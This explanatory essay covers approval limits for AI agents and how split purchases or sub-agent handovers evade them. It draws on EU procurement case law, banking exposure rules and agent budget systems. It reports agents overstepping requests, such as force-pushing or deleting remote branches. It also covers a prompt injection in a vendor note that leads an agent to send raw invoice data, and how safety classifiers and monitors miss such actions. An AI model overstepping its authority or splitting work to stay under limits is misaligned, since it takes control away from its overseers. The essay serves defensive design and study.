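The most direct evidence of purpose is the principal's request. "Fit out the meeting room" states the purpose at the right level for grouping actions, but many requests don't specify that level. Anthropic describes a user who asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program's code). The agent tried to delete branches on a remote server, but the user could have meant only the ones on their own computer.

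Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model couldn't resolve some of these ambiguities, because they depend on facts about the user that aren't in the request. They cite research in which letting agents ask for clarification improved task success by up to 74%. An office agent could ask at the start whether the desks, screen and chairs are one job. Otherwise the manager might split the job without noticing, by asking for desks on Monday and a screen on Thursday.

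If a task label is set before work begins, software can match purchases to it exactly. The manager opens a task called "Meeting room", and the agent attaches that label to each purchase. Wang and colleagues make a similar comparison with file permissions. Software can check with certainty whether a file is in a permitted folder, but a model has to guess what the user would accept when it is asked whether reading a password file is relevant to fixing a web application.

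Grouping by label works only if the labels are chosen well, though. The agent could file the chairs under "General supplies" or, if it can open tasks itself, open four tasks for one room. Letting only the manager open tasks prevents the second problem but not the first.

Labels can also go out of date. Wang and colleagues found that permissions set at the start of a session often stop matching the task as it changes, and that clicking "always allow" widens them with no systematic way to narrow them again. If a "Meeting room" label stayed open all year, replacement bulbs and whiteboard pens would be added to it, and each would need approval because the total was already over $1,000.

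The agent may know best why it bought something, for example that it chose the chairs to go with the desks. But relying on its account lets the agent influence the check on its own work. Anthropic removes Claude's messages from the record that the auto mode classifier reads, so that Claude can't persuade the classifier that, for example, the user had implicitly approved an action. It also removes the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on a test of actions in which Claude had overstepped. Anthropic thinks this is because a shorter record is easier to read and leaves less room for Claude's framing.

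An honest account can cause trouble too, since "to get some chairs" is a true answer. One could accept the agent's account only when it puts a purchase into a larger group. The worst result would then be an unnecessary request, unless the manager has already approved a whole job. In that case, the agent could describe a sofa as part of the approved meeting room and avoid a request it would otherwise have to make.

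The remaining option is for a separate model to infer the purpose from the instructions and actions. Anthropic's classifier does something close to this, reading the user's messages and the agent's tool calls to decide what the user authorised. Anthropic also tried a version that read only the tool calls, which missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly requested. This fits the argument above, because the tool calls alone didn't show what the user wanted.

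This approach was uncommon in the spring of 2026. Wang and colleagues found that none of the 21 production systems they surveyed checked each action against the user's original request ("intent anchoring"). Anthropic's classifier, described in March, seems to come close. Wang and colleagues also warn that an attacker who can mislead the agent may be able to mislead the model that checks it. Keeping tool results away from the classifier reduces that risk. Anthropic tested its classifier on dangerous actions, not on sorting purchases into jobs, so its error rates are only a rough guide to how well a model would group the purchases in the ledger.

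### Losing the purpose in a handover

An agent can lose the purpose of a job when it passes parts of the job to other agents. Coding agents often do this through an orchestrator, an agent that divides the work among sub-agents. Anthropic explains that a sub-agent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of the user's message. To a classifier that looks only inside the sub-agent, the tasks "look fully authorized", even if the user never asked for them.

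Suppose the manager asks for a meeting room and the orchestrator tells four sub-agents to buy desk parts, a screen, chairs and installation. Each sub-agent receives a complete instruction and follows it. A model that inferred the purpose from each sub-agent's record would find four separate jobs, the largest costing $700.

Anthropic therefore runs the classifier when the orchestrator hands out a task, while the task can still be compared with the user's request. The classifier can then block the handover. It runs again when the sub-agent finishes, checking everything the sub-agent did in case malicious text manipulated the sub-agent during the task. This second check can only add a warning to the results, which would be too late for an approval limit because the sub-agent would already have ordered the chairs.

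Neither check totals the spending. To keep one total for the room, the software would have to copy the task label into each sub-agent's instructions and charge all four purchases to the same account. Labels have an advantage over inferred purposes here because software can copy a label exactly, while each new model would have to infer the purpose again from less information.

### What approval of a purpose covers

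An action can serve the principal's goal without the principal having agreed to it. Anthropic instructs its classifier to require the user's authorisation for an action, even when the action is related to the user's goal. Even so, when Anthropic examined overreaching actions that the classifier missed in the test described earlier, most of the misses came from misjudging the user's consent.

In one example, a user said "Clean up the PR" (pull request, a set of proposed code changes), and the agent used a force-push, which can overwrite the code's shared history. A force-push might well help tidy up a pull request, but the user hadn't mentioned it. In other cases, the classifier treated approval of one action as approval of a similar one. Anthropic tried to fix these errors by changing the classifier's instructions, but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

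The classifier works in two stages. The first is quick and is instructed to block when in doubt. It missed 6.6% of the overreaching actions and flagged 8.5% of ordinary ones. The second stage reasons about the flagged actions. It reduced the share of ordinary actions wrongly blocked to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. More than half of the misses were actions that the first stage had flagged and the second had allowed. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%.

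The office agent could make the same mistake. Suppose the manager approves the meeting room at $2,250 and the agent later orders a $900 painting for it. The painting serves the approved purpose, so a purpose rule should add it to the room's total, but the manager agreed to a room without a painting. If the approved amount were recorded along with the purpose, comparing it with the new total of $3,150 would reveal the difference.

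### Splitting public contracts

Public bodies faced the problem of split purchases long before software agents did. EU law requires them to follow set tendering procedures for contracts above certain values, so a body can try to avoid those procedures by dividing a large contract into smaller ones. Article 5 of *Directive 2014/24/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014) bans subdividing a purchase with the effect of keeping it outside the rules, "unless justified by objective reasons".

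Under the same article, if a building project, a service or a purchase of similar supplies may lead to several contracts, called lots, the public body must add up their estimated values. If the total reaches the threshold, the rules apply to each lot. For supplies and services bought regularly, the body adds up contracts of the same type over 12 months or a financial year. Purchases by separate units of one organisation usually count together, unless a unit is independently responsible for its buying.

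One advantage of this rule over a running total is that the public body has to estimate the value of the whole project when it starts the procedure, before it has spent anything. A similar rule would require the office agent to ask the manager to approve the meeting room project on day 1, if a plan existed by then.

Under an exception for small lots, a body can award a supply or service lot below €80,000, or a works lot below €1 million, without the full procedures, as long as such lots make up no more than 20% of the total. An approval limit could include a similar exception so that minor items don't hold up a job. The desk parts cost $450, exactly 20% of the $2,250 for the meeting room, so the agent could order them while the manager considered the rest.

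In September 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the EU's three main procurement directives with a single regulation, as the law firm Jones Day describes in *Commission Proposes EU Public Procurement Act*. The examples below come from the directives and their predecessors.

### The electricity networks of the Vendée

The Court of Justice's *Commission v France* (2000) shows how a court decides which contracts belong together. Sydev coordinated electrification for groups of municipalities in the French département of Vendée. In December 1994 it invited bids for 37 contracts, worth 609 million francs in total, for three years of work on electricity supply and street lighting. It advertised only six of them across the EU.

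EU rules applied to building work worth at least 5 million ecus (about 34 million francs), the ecu being the EU's accounting currency at the time. The European Commission argued that all 37 contracts were parts of one piece of work that the French authorities had split by type and by area. France replied that each group of municipalities had made its own contracts for its own network, so each contract should count separately.

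The directive then in force defined a "work" as the result of building activities that, taken as a whole, fulfil an economic and technical function by themselves. This is a test of functional unity, meaning that the results must work together as one thing. The Court held that neither the number of public bodies involved nor a single company's ability to do all the work could decide whether the activities formed a single "work". It gave the example of a road crossing several districts, each responsible for its own section. Counting each section separately could keep the whole road below the threshold.

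Applying the test gave three different results:

- Electricity supply and street lighting were separate works. One carries electricity to customers, who pay for what they use. The other lights public places, and local people pay for it regardless of how much each of them benefits.
- The electricity networks across the département were one work. They could be connected to one another, and together they supplied electricity to consumers in the Vendée. The 19 electricity contracts came to 483 million francs, so France had broken the rules by splitting them.
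- The street lighting networks were not one work. Each did the same job in its own area, but none needed to connect to the others, and the Commission hadn't shown that they formed a unit.

The difference between the last two results is useful for grouping an agent's purchases, because two things can have the same kind of function without serving one function together. Chairs for two unrelated meeting rooms would be like the lighting networks, while chairs and a desk for the same room would be more like the electricity networks. Grouping purchases by type would miss this distinction.

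France also objected that purposes can be nested. The Vendée's networks connect to high-voltage lines, so France argued that the Commission's reasoning would make any work on the national grid part of a single project. The Court of Justice replied that each case depends on its context. It grouped the contracts at the level of the département because Sydev had started and coordinated them and had issued similar notices at the same time for one geographical area.

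This is a sensible answer, but it doesn't come from the functional test, since the national grid supplies electricity just as the Vendée's networks do. The Court had earlier treated a single contracting body as supporting evidence that could not be decisive, yet it relied on Sydev's coordination to decide how far the group extended. For the meeting room, the equivalent evidence might be a single request from the manager or one plan covering all four purchases. If the agent bought the same items over several months without a common plan, the Court's approach would give less guidance.

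Under this test, services can count as one purchase even when the buyer has a budgetary reason for splitting the work into phases. In a later case, *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2012), the municipality of Niedernhausen had renovated a public hall in phases for that reason. The architects' services exceeded the threshold in total, and the Court of Justice found that awarding them without an EU-wide tender broke the rules.

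In *Spain v Commission* (2013), the EU's General Court held that contracts can form one work if they share either an economic or a technical function. The legal scholar Albert Sanchez Graells writes in *Avoidance of EU #publicprocurement rules by artificial contract split* that they don't need to share both. Requiring only one shared function makes the groups larger. The Court of Justice later set the judgment aside because the Commission had missed a deadline, so it is weaker authority than the French case.

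### Intention or connection

Spain also argued that the Commission had to prove an intention to avoid the rules. The General Court held that it made no difference whether the split was deliberate, negligent or the result of technical difficulties. Sanchez Graells (2016), in *Assessing the public administration's intention in EU economic law*, argues that the EU courts had been moving this way for years. Even where a rule referred to intention, they looked at whether a split had the forbidden effect and whether there was a good objective reason for it.

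His case for this approach is partly practical, because a public body consists of many people and it is hard to say whose intention should count. The same difficulty could arise with an orchestrator and four sub-agents, whose purchases could avoid a limit even if none of them intended it. However, Advocate General Jacobs, who advised the Court in the French case, thought that the intentional element couldn't be eliminated. As Sanchez Graells reads him, he still tested for it by asking whether the split had an objective justification.

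US rules give the reason for a split more weight. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *13.003 Policy* (2025) bars officials from breaking down a requirement into smaller purchases "merely to" use simpler procedures or avoid the rules for purchases above the lowest threshold. "Merely" seems to allow splits made for another genuine reason, such as a better price from a second vendor. The US government is now rewriting the regulation, but *FAR Overhaul*, the interim text for simplified purchases, keeps the ban and the word "merely". Formal rules to replace the interim texts are in public consultation, according to the law firm Schwabe's *The Revolutionary FAR Overhaul Enters Phase Two*.

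A test of intention would miss an accidental split, as the US ban on structuring cash deposits does. It is also awkward to apply before a purchase, when there may be little evidence of a pattern, so it is better suited to deciding afterwards whether someone did wrong.

Intention can usefully settle the level at which purchases are grouped. If an agent's records show that it divided a $2,250 job to stay below $1,000, reviewers don't need to decide whether the job was the furniture, the room or the office, because the agent had already treated those purchases as one job.

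For an approval limit, a test of connection is the better main rule, and it can be stricter than the European procurement rule, under which a public body with a good reason for splitting a contract may not have to add up the parts. An office agent may have an excellent reason to buy the screen and the chairs separately, but that doesn't justify leaving the manager out, because the agent can still add up their cost.

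Deciding which purchases are connected is difficult even for officials who work under the same law. Spanish law limits the small contracts that public bodies can award without a competition, and Civio's *Thousands of public contracts fail to comply with the law* (2020) found that the country's advisory boards disagreed about which of those contracts to add together. The strictest boards, those for the Basque Country, Aragon and Madrid, added up all the small contracts that a body gave to the same company within each of three broad categories (goods, services and works), even if the contracts were for different things.

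## Grouping by shared counterparty and by shared resource

Spain's strictest advisory boards added up everything a public body bought from the same company, so they didn't have to ask what each contract was for. A grouping rule for an agent can similarly use the counterparty as its aggregation key, meaning whoever is on the other side of a step, or it can use the resource that the step uses or changes. Software can usually read both from a record without judging anyone's intentions.

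The table applies these keys to the ledger, with the usual $1,000 limit and a window that covers all nine days.

| Key | Running totals after day 9 | Purchases sent to the manager |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Mart $1,050, Alder $950, Birch $700, Cedar $600 | Keyboards |
| Budget | Facilities $1,850, IT $1,100, Events $350 | Screen, chairs, installation |
| Company bank account | $3,300 | Lunch, keyboards, screen, chairs, installation |

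### Adding up by counterparty

The counterparty is the payee for a payment, each recipient for a message, and whoever gets the data for a file or a database query. The measure changes too, from dollars paid to messages sent or records disclosed.

One step can have several counterparties. In Zhang's Agent libOS, an operation with several recipients must declare all of them, not just a main one. A running total for each counterparty needs the same rule. If an agent emails 40 customer records to a colleague and copies in a supplier, both recipients' totals should rise by 40.

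Grouping the ledger by vendor gives the wrong result in both cases. The paper, lunch and keyboards bring Mart's total to $1,050, so the manager gets a request about three unrelated purchases. Alder's two purchases are both for the meeting room, but they total only $950, and the room's other two purchases come from Birch and Cedar, so no single vendor's share of the room spending exceeds the limit.

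These errors arise in ordinary purchasing. A general store or an online marketplace serves many projects at once, so grouping by counterparty combines unrelated purchases. A single project often needs several suppliers, so the same grouping can also separate related purchases. An agent that looks for the best price on each item will tend to use more suppliers, which makes this second error more likely.

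A limit per vendor also gives the agent a new allowance with each new vendor. Under the $1,000 limit, it could spend $10,000 at ten vendors without approval. *AESP* supports per-vendor limits, such as a policy that lets an agent pay one vendor up to 100 USDC. A list of allowed payees, like the one in an AP2 mandate, at least stops the agent from adding vendors.

Auditors sometimes combine the vendor with other details. FEDweek reports that the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs matched card transactions by date, merchant name, card number and amount. This flagged about 226,000 potential split purchases, worth more than $560 million in total, under a $10,000 threshold. But 226,000 purchases of more than $10,000 each would total over $2.26 billion, so either the count refers to individual transactions or many of the flagged purchases never exceeded $10,000. On the ledger,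 matching by vendor and date would pick out only the three unrelated purchases from Mart.

Grouping by counterparty works better when the principal is concerned about the counterparty itself, as a manager worried about favouritism would be. Likewise, a limit on messages per recipient could stop an agent from pestering one customer, though it wouldn't stop the agent from sending one message each to 5,000 customers.

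### One party under several names

A total for each counterparty is right only if the software can identify which records concern the same party, a task called entity resolution. Suppose Alder and Cedar are two trading names of one company, which has sold the office $1,550 of goods and services for the meeting room. The software has separate totals of $950 and $600, and neither exceeds the limit.

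Kurady and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their detector, and the Alder and Cedar example shows why a full record doesn't help. The record has the right date and price for the chairs, and lists them under a name the seller really uses. A longer history would only add more correct entries to the wrong groups. Kurady and colleagues write that keeping more records can't repair a total "assembled over the wrong partition", meaning the wrong division of records into groups.

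The missing evidence has to come from another source, such as a company register or a shared bank account. Even then, software can make the opposite mistake and combine two unrelated firms that are both called Birch. A marketplace causes a similar problem if every payment lists it as the payee, because one name then covers many sellers.

Banks face the same task when they limit how much they could lose if one borrower fails. An international standard published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) requires a bank to treat a group of connected counterparties as one and add up its exposures to all of them. According to a BIS summary, two parties are connected if one controls the other, directly or indirectly, or if financial trouble at one would also cause trouble at the other.

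The second test reflects a bank's particular worry that borrowers could fail together. An office manager concerned about favouritism would want to know whether Alder and Cedar had the same owner, but might not care whether one could survive without the other. So what counts as one counterparty depends partly on what the limit is for. The tests are also hard to apply. A BIS paper on supervision puts identifying connected groups first among the challenges it discusses, and notes that finding a connection doesn't always lead to adding up the exposures.

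### Adding up by resource

A resource key groups steps by what they use up or change, such as a budget line, a bank account, a file, a database table or a permission. For a permission, the measure could be the number of people who receive it. If an agent may share a confidential folder with up to ten people, adding them one at a time should count the same as adding them all at once.

Grouping the ledger by budget works better than grouping it by vendor. On day 8 the chairs bring the Facilities total to $1,350. The desk parts and chairs account for $1,050 of that, so the meeting room alone justifies the request. This closes the gap as defined in the first section, although the office paid for the desk parts a week earlier.

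The manager still doesn't see the room as one job. By day 9 its cost is split into two partial sums. Facilities has $1,550 for the room mixed with $300 of printer paper, and IT has $700 for the room mixed with $400 of keyboards. The request about the screen is over-escalation, because IT exceeds $1,000 only if the keyboards count too. The manager may be glad to hear about the screen, but the agent wouldn't have sent the request in a week without keyboards.

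The result also depends on which budget the agent charges for each purchase. If it had charged the chairs to Events, no budget would have contained more than $950 of room purchases, and the gap would have returned. An agent that chooses its own budget codes could cause this by accident.

Resources can be nested, as purposes can. Facilities spending is part of the office's spending, which is part of the company's. The company's bank account is the widest resource in the table, and grouping by it gives the same result as a lifetime cap. Budgets are easier to use than purposes in one respect, because the company has already named the levels in its accounts. But it drew them up for accounting, so a budget line may not match anything a manager wants to approve.

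### Ten sub-agents with $1,000 each

An approval limit is itself a resource when several agents work under it. Suppose an orchestrator may spend $1,000 without approval, and it hands its work to ten sub-agents. If each gets its own $1,000 limit, together they can spend $10,000 without approval. No sub-agent has exceeded its limit, because the rule adds up spending separately for each agent.

Some current products apply a limit to each user separately, and the setting's name may not make that obvious. Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits* describes caps on what developers spend on model calls. An "organization" cap of $500 a month applies to each developer and is, in Anthropic's words, "not a shared pool", so a company with 200 developers could spend $100,000 a month under it.

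Anthropic's *Session budgets*, which covers the cost of running agents, describes both designs. All the agents in one session share a single budget. A cap set on a deployment, which can start many sessions, applies to each session separately. With a $20 cap and one session a day, a deployment could spend about $600 in a month. A session that reaches its cap pauses until someone changes or removes the cap, so the cap works much like an approval limit.

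One of the two main ways to keep the total from multiplying is to divide the limit. In *Concordat*, from October 2026, budgets cover tokens (the units of text that a model processes), tool calls and dollars, and each child's allowance comes out of its parent's. An orchestrator with $1,000 that gives ten sub-agents $100 each has nothing left to spend or hand over. A child can't have an unlimited budget for a resource if its parent's budget for it is limited. Dollar spending counts against the budget only if the application reports it.

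Khan enforces a similar rule before the program runs. Khan's budgets are written in Rust, a programming language that can prevent code from copying a value or using it after giving it away. A program that tries to spend the same budget twice won't compile. This protects only a single running program, not agents spread across several computers. *L3M* (2026), another system for running agents, treats the child's allowance as a loan from the parent.

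If the orchestrator divides its $1,000 limit among four sub-agents, their allowances can't cover the meeting room's $2,250 of purchases, so at least one sub-agent has to ask for approval. But it may ask only about a $700 screen, without knowing that the other three are buying things for the same room.

The second way is to keep one shared total. Zhang's system charges each use of a resource to the agent responsible and to every agent above it. If we apply this to money, the desk parts and screen bring the orchestrator's total to $1,150, even if each sub-agent has its own $1,000 limit. The manager then gets a request that can include the full total. Docker's *Budget* similarly lets a developer limit the cost of running agents, either with one ceiling that covers every agent in a run or with named budgets that particular agents opt into.

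A shared total groups everything the orchestrator does, so it has the same weakness as any other broad key, which is that it combines unrelated purchases. If the orchestrator also buys the office's paper and lunch, those purchases count towards the same $1,000 as the room.

Sharing a budget also requires the agents to stay in contact. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) explains why. Suppose two agents lose contact when the budget has enough left for one more payment. Neither can tell whether the other has made it, so if both may go ahead, they can overspend. The payment is safe only if it was assigned to one of them in advance. Dividing the budget therefore lets agents keep working while disconnected, but one may run out of money while another has some to spare.

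### Ceilings that are not running balances

A budget can shrink at each handover without being divided among the agents. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) describes the Agent Identity Protocol, a March 2026 proposal for proving which agent is acting and on whose authority. The protocol uses signed digital passes called tokens. An agent that hands over work adds a signed block to the token, and it can reduce the permissions or the budget but can't increase them. In one example, an orchestrator with a $5.00 budget gives a research agent $0.50, and the research agent gives its own helper $0.10.

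In Concordat, the orchestrator would now have $4.50. In the Agent Identity Protocol, its budget is still $5.00, because each figure is a ceiling on one token, not a running balance. The orchestrator could give ten agents $5.00 each, and every token would be valid because none exceeds its parent's ceiling. Nor does the software that checks a token add up what the agent has spent under that token.

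The protocol limits how many times in a row agents can hand over work, with a default of three, but it doesn't limit the total number of agents. If every agent handed work to ten others, three levels would contain 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 agents. With a ceiling of $1,000 each, they could spend $1.11 million in total.

Prakash acknowledges this limitation and leaves total spending to the software that runs the agents. The tokens can record what a task cost, but only after the fact, and by default the agent reports the figure. In Prakash's security tests, the protocol rejected all 600 attacks, including forged tokens and attempts to use forbidden tools. None of the six kinds of attack involved combining several valid tokens to exceed their parent's budget.

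The receiving software can check a ceiling in under a millisecond without consulting a shared record, while a balance has to be stored and updated after every payment. A system can also combine the two. In *Bounded Agents* (2026), limits can only get smaller down the chain, but the system also keeps a record of the session's earlier actions and checks it before each new one.

### Taking back unused money

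Dividing a budget is less wasteful if agents return what they don't need. *Agent Contracts* (2026) sets out a rule under which the children's budgets can't add up to more than the parent's, and any unspent money goes into a shared pool. It suggests holding back 10–15% at the start for unexpected costs:

pool = reserve + total unspent money from finished agents

Suppose the manager approves $2,500 for the meeting room. The orchestrator keeps $250 in reserve and gives its sub-agents $500 for desk parts, $800 for a screen, $600 for chairs and $350 for installation. The first three spend $450, $700 and $600, so they return $150 and the reserve grows to $400. Installation costs $500, and the reserve can cover the $150 shortfall. *Agent Contracts* reports no violations of its budget rule in 50 test runs of a research task.

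The pool is safe only if returned money is really unspent. Zhu and Wang give an example in which two workers, A and B, may make one payment each:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment but gets no reply.
3. The controlling software assumes that A has failed and returns A's allowance to the parent.
4. B gets that allowance and makes another payment.
5. A's original payment goes through.

The workers have made three payments with permission for two, although the budgets always added up correctly. Zhu and Wang therefore keep an uncertain payment charged to the budget until there is reliable evidence of what happened. If no evidence ever arrives, the software can write off the allowance but can't reuse it. At every moment, their accounts must satisfy

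available + in transit + reserved + uncertain + spent + written off = issued.

This extends the earlier rule, for a $900 payment that got no reply, to a team of agents. It also covers a helper that works for two agents at once. If both agents pass it a reference to the same $500, the helper can spend only $500, not $1,000. Spending stayed within the budget in Zhu and Wang's tests with crashes, lost connections and late payments. Their guarantee depends on every payment passing through a gateway that checks permission and recognises repeats.

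### When the resource is what needs protecting

Grouping by resource leaves no gap when the principal wants to protect the resource itself. Suppose an agent may delete up to 500 records from a customer table without approval, and it deletes them in batches of 40. If the limit applied to each command separately, the agent could empty a table of 10,000 records in 250 batches without ever needing approval. A running total for the table reaches 480 after 12 batches, so the 13th needs approval.

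If the principal cares about how many records disappear from a table, a set of steps should require approval when together they delete more records than the limit allows. Whenever that happens, the running total for the table also exceeds the limit, because it includes every deletion from the table and no step can reduce it. This is true regardless of why the agent deleted the records or how it divided the work.

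The same reasoning applies to money. If the person in charge of the Facilities budget wants to know when more than $1,000 has left it, $1,850 is the right total, including the printer paper. For that person, grouping the ledger by budget produces neither error. It is a problem only for the manager who wants to approve the meeting room, because the spending on the room is split between two totals.

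The guarantee has conditions, and real systems can break them:

- The software must count every way of reaching the resource. If a second agent or an administrator's tool can delete records without adding to the total, the gap returns.
- The window must match the concern. If the total returns to zero each night, the agent can delete 500 records every day.
- The total must count deletions, not changes in the size of the table. Otherwise the agent could delete 600 records, add 600 new ones and appear to have done nothing.
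- The resource must be the right one. If the agent's routine work includes removing expired records, and the principal doesn't mind, they will use up the allowance. The limit should then cover only current customers' records.

Zhu and Wang give another example that doesn't involve money, an agent that responds to technical failures and may make at most 20 changes to a live system. Data reads are harder to measure because an agent can read the same record twice. *FactGate* (Wu, 2026) describes a gateway that limits how many distinct facts a task can obtain from a dataset. Suppose an agent needs the ID and amount for three customers. One query returns three rows, while separate queries for the IDs and the amounts return six. A limit on rows would count the second method as twice as much, but FactGate counts the same six values either way. If the agent repeats a query, FactGate doesn't count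 those values again.

FactGate also counts the facts behind an answer. An average salary, for example, may depend on every salary in a table. Queries through FactGate took about 22 to 144 times as long as direct queries, and it could handle only 55% of 40 test queries written by language models. FactGate also doesn't limit what an agent can infer from the answers it gets.

A task and all its sub-tasks share one total of released facts, so handing work to sub-agents doesn't increase how many facts they can obtain. But each task has its own allowance of requests, 128 by default, and even a refused request can reveal a little about the data. Ten tasks sharing one limit on facts could therefore collect up to 1,280 refusals. A new top-level task gets a new allowance of both facts and requests. If a person approves a similar task every morning, the agent can obtain more of the dataset each day,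 and only that person can stop it.

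## Grouping by shared effect

Deletions from one customer table are easy to add up because they all affect the same resource. Steps that affect different resources can also produce one result, like the earlier pair of commands that copied a password file and then uploaded the copy. An effect rule counts steps together if they jointly produce one outcome. The outcome is the aggregation key, and the window stays open until the outcome is complete.

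Grouping by shared effect is close to grouping by purpose, but the reasons behind a step don't matter. If four sub-agents each buy one item without knowing about the others, and the office ends up with a new meeting room, the four purchases share an effect even though no sub-agent was trying to create the room. If the agent buys chairs for the room and a colleague moves them to the canteen, a purpose rule still counts the chairs towards the room, but an effect rule doesn't.

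Grouping the ledger's purchases by the outcome "a usable meeting room" selects the same four purchases the manager grouped, which cost $2,250 in total. But the room isn't usable until day 9, and the evidence that the purchases belong together builds up slowly. The table is based on the assumption that the installer's order names the room.

| Day | New purchase | Total for the room | What someone could tell from the purchases |
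|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desk parts | $450 | The office is getting a desk |
| 4 | Wall screen | $1,150 | The desk and screen may be for one room |
| 8 | Chairs | $1,750 | A meeting room is now a likely explanation |
| 9 | Installation | $2,250 | All four purchases are for the meeting room |

Before day 4, nothing shows that the desk parts belong to anything larger. If the software makes the connection when the agent orders the screen, the manager gets a request after the office has spent $450. If it makes the connection only at the installer's order, the office has already spent $1,750. Only software that always connects purchases immediately can guarantee that no more than $1,000 goes towards one outcome before the first request.

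### The Cumulative Consent Ledger

Effects are easier to trace when the steps involve files, because a computer can record which file came from which. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an approval system built on such records, the Cumulative Consent Ledger (CCL).

In their main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note that contains an attacker's instructions, and it copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks to send `report.csv` to the auditor. The tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. A person who sees only this request has little reason to refuse it, although sending the file would give the auditor the raw rows, which the user ruled out.

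Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by relating the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself. CCL looks for both kinds in four steps:

1. A recorder that the agent can't influence logs each operation, with its actual arguments, the resources involved and the observed effects. It never relies on the agent's own account.
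2. CCL adds the event to a lineage graph, which records what the agent derived from what, what it copied where, and who gained access. A new file inherits the ancestry of everything that went into it. If L(z) is the ancestry of file z, and the agent makes z′ from z₁ to zₖ, then L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ). So `report.csv` stays linked to the raw invoice rows.
3. Before an action with real consequences, CCL projects the combined effect of that action and the history behind it. Here, a file built from raw invoice rows would go to the auditor.
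4. It compares this effect with the user's original restriction and reaches one of three verdicts. The verdict is "unknown" if the graph is too incomplete to judge the action, "violation" if the effect breaks the restriction, and "allowed" otherwise.

The reviewer sees the restriction in the user's own words, the exact pending action, and a short statement of the combined effect, with links to the events that support it. The screen doesn't show the verdict, so the reviewer still has to judge whether the effect breaks the restriction. A company can also use the verdict to automatically block actions judged to be violations or unknown.

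The inheritance rule is deliberately cautious and applies even when a file contains little of the data used to make it. A file of totals also comes from raw rows, so tracing a file's sources isn't enough to distinguish the report the user wanted from the one they prohibited. CCL must also account for how the agent derived the file.

CCL groups steps by effect and checks whether the user prohibited the combined effect. It does not keep a running total or check whether the effect is too large. To enforce a $1,000 limit, it would also need to record what each step cost and which purchases contributed to the same outcome.

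### How reviewers and the monitor performed

Hossain and colleagues tested the display on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 for each of four versions. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for 960 decisions in total.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
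| Prompt with exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| User's restriction and full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| CCL | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The log and CCL contained the same facts, but CCL assembled them into one effect, so the difference between their results measures the value of assembling them. That difference is uncertain: after adjusting for task type, workflow length and other factors, the researchers estimated that CCL reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

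CCL gave no advantage on violations that resulted from a dependency across several steps. Reviewers approved 7 of 30 with the log and the same number with CCL. The numbers are small, but the result is disappointing because reviewers most need help with long chains. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one statement is too compressed to convey several intermediate files, and suggest a compact diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

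Half of the requests the volunteers saw were unsafe. Real reviewers would also see far fewer unsafe requests, so approval fatigue could matter more. People might trust CCL and stop checking if it confidently described the wrong effect, but the study has not tested this because it used only correct statements.

The system test measured how well the monitor worked without a human reviewer. Two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, each worked through 120 runs containing an attack and 120 benign runs. The Llama agent carried out an unauthorised effect in 52 of the 120 attack runs with the gate off and in 6 with it on. The gate also reduced the number of benign tasks it completed from 104 to 100. The Qwen results were similar, with unsafe effects falling from 58 to 7. Stronger agents might fall for fewer attacks or carry them out in subtler ways, so these rates are a poor guide to current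 products.

The researchers removed the monitor's parts one at a time to find out which ones mattered. They also tested the monitor against attacks designed to adapt to it, and with incomplete records.

| Monitor, with the Llama agent | Cumulative violations detected, of 80 | Unsafe effects carried out, of 120 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 69 | 6 |
| Without lineage links | 48 | 18 |
| Without the user's restriction | 30 | 27 |
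| Without cumulative state | 16 | 31 |
| Complete, against adapted attacks | 60 | 12 |
| Complete, with partial records | 51 | 8 |

Cumulative state is the monitor's record of earlier steps. Without it, detection fell from 69 of 80 to 16 of 80, which supports the argument by Kurady and colleagues that better checks on single steps can't replace such a record.

With partial records, the gate still stopped most unsafe effects, but partly by blocking actions it couldn't evaluate, and only 76.7% of benign tasks finished. Hossain and colleagues warn that real tools may not supply the complete, trustworthy records CCL assumes, and they offer no guarantee for unfamiliar tools, unobserved side effects or ambiguous restrictions.

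An office agent's purchases would leave even less evidence. No software records that the desk, screen and chairs end up in the same room, so on day 1 the right verdict on the desk parts is "unknown". Blocking unknowns would delay almost any purchase that might be part of a larger job, but the gate would miss the start of every job if it allowed them. Hossain and colleagues suggest sending unknowns to a person and stating what evidence is missing. For the office, that could mean asking the manager on day 1 whether the desk parts belong to a larger job. This would help when they do, but would be a nuisance for most desk purchases.

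### One occurrence or two at the World Trade Center

CCL also has an advantage because its user has already named the forbidden outcome. Without a named outcome, people can know almost everything that happened and still disagree about whether it was one effect or several. The largest dispute of this kind followed the attacks of September 11, 2001.

In July 2001, Silverstein Properties, which had won a 99-year lease on the World Trade Center, obtained about $3.5 billion of insurance "per occurrence" from about two dozen insurers. Two hijacked planes then destroyed the towers, causing losses far above that amount. Silverstein and the other parties with an interest in the property could recover up to $3.5 billion if the attack was one occurrence, or up to $7 billion if it was two. The Second Circuit set out these stakes in *World Trade Center Properties v. Hartford Fire* (2003). Only one insurer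 had issued a final policy by the day of the attack, so the court had to work out each insurer's terms individually.

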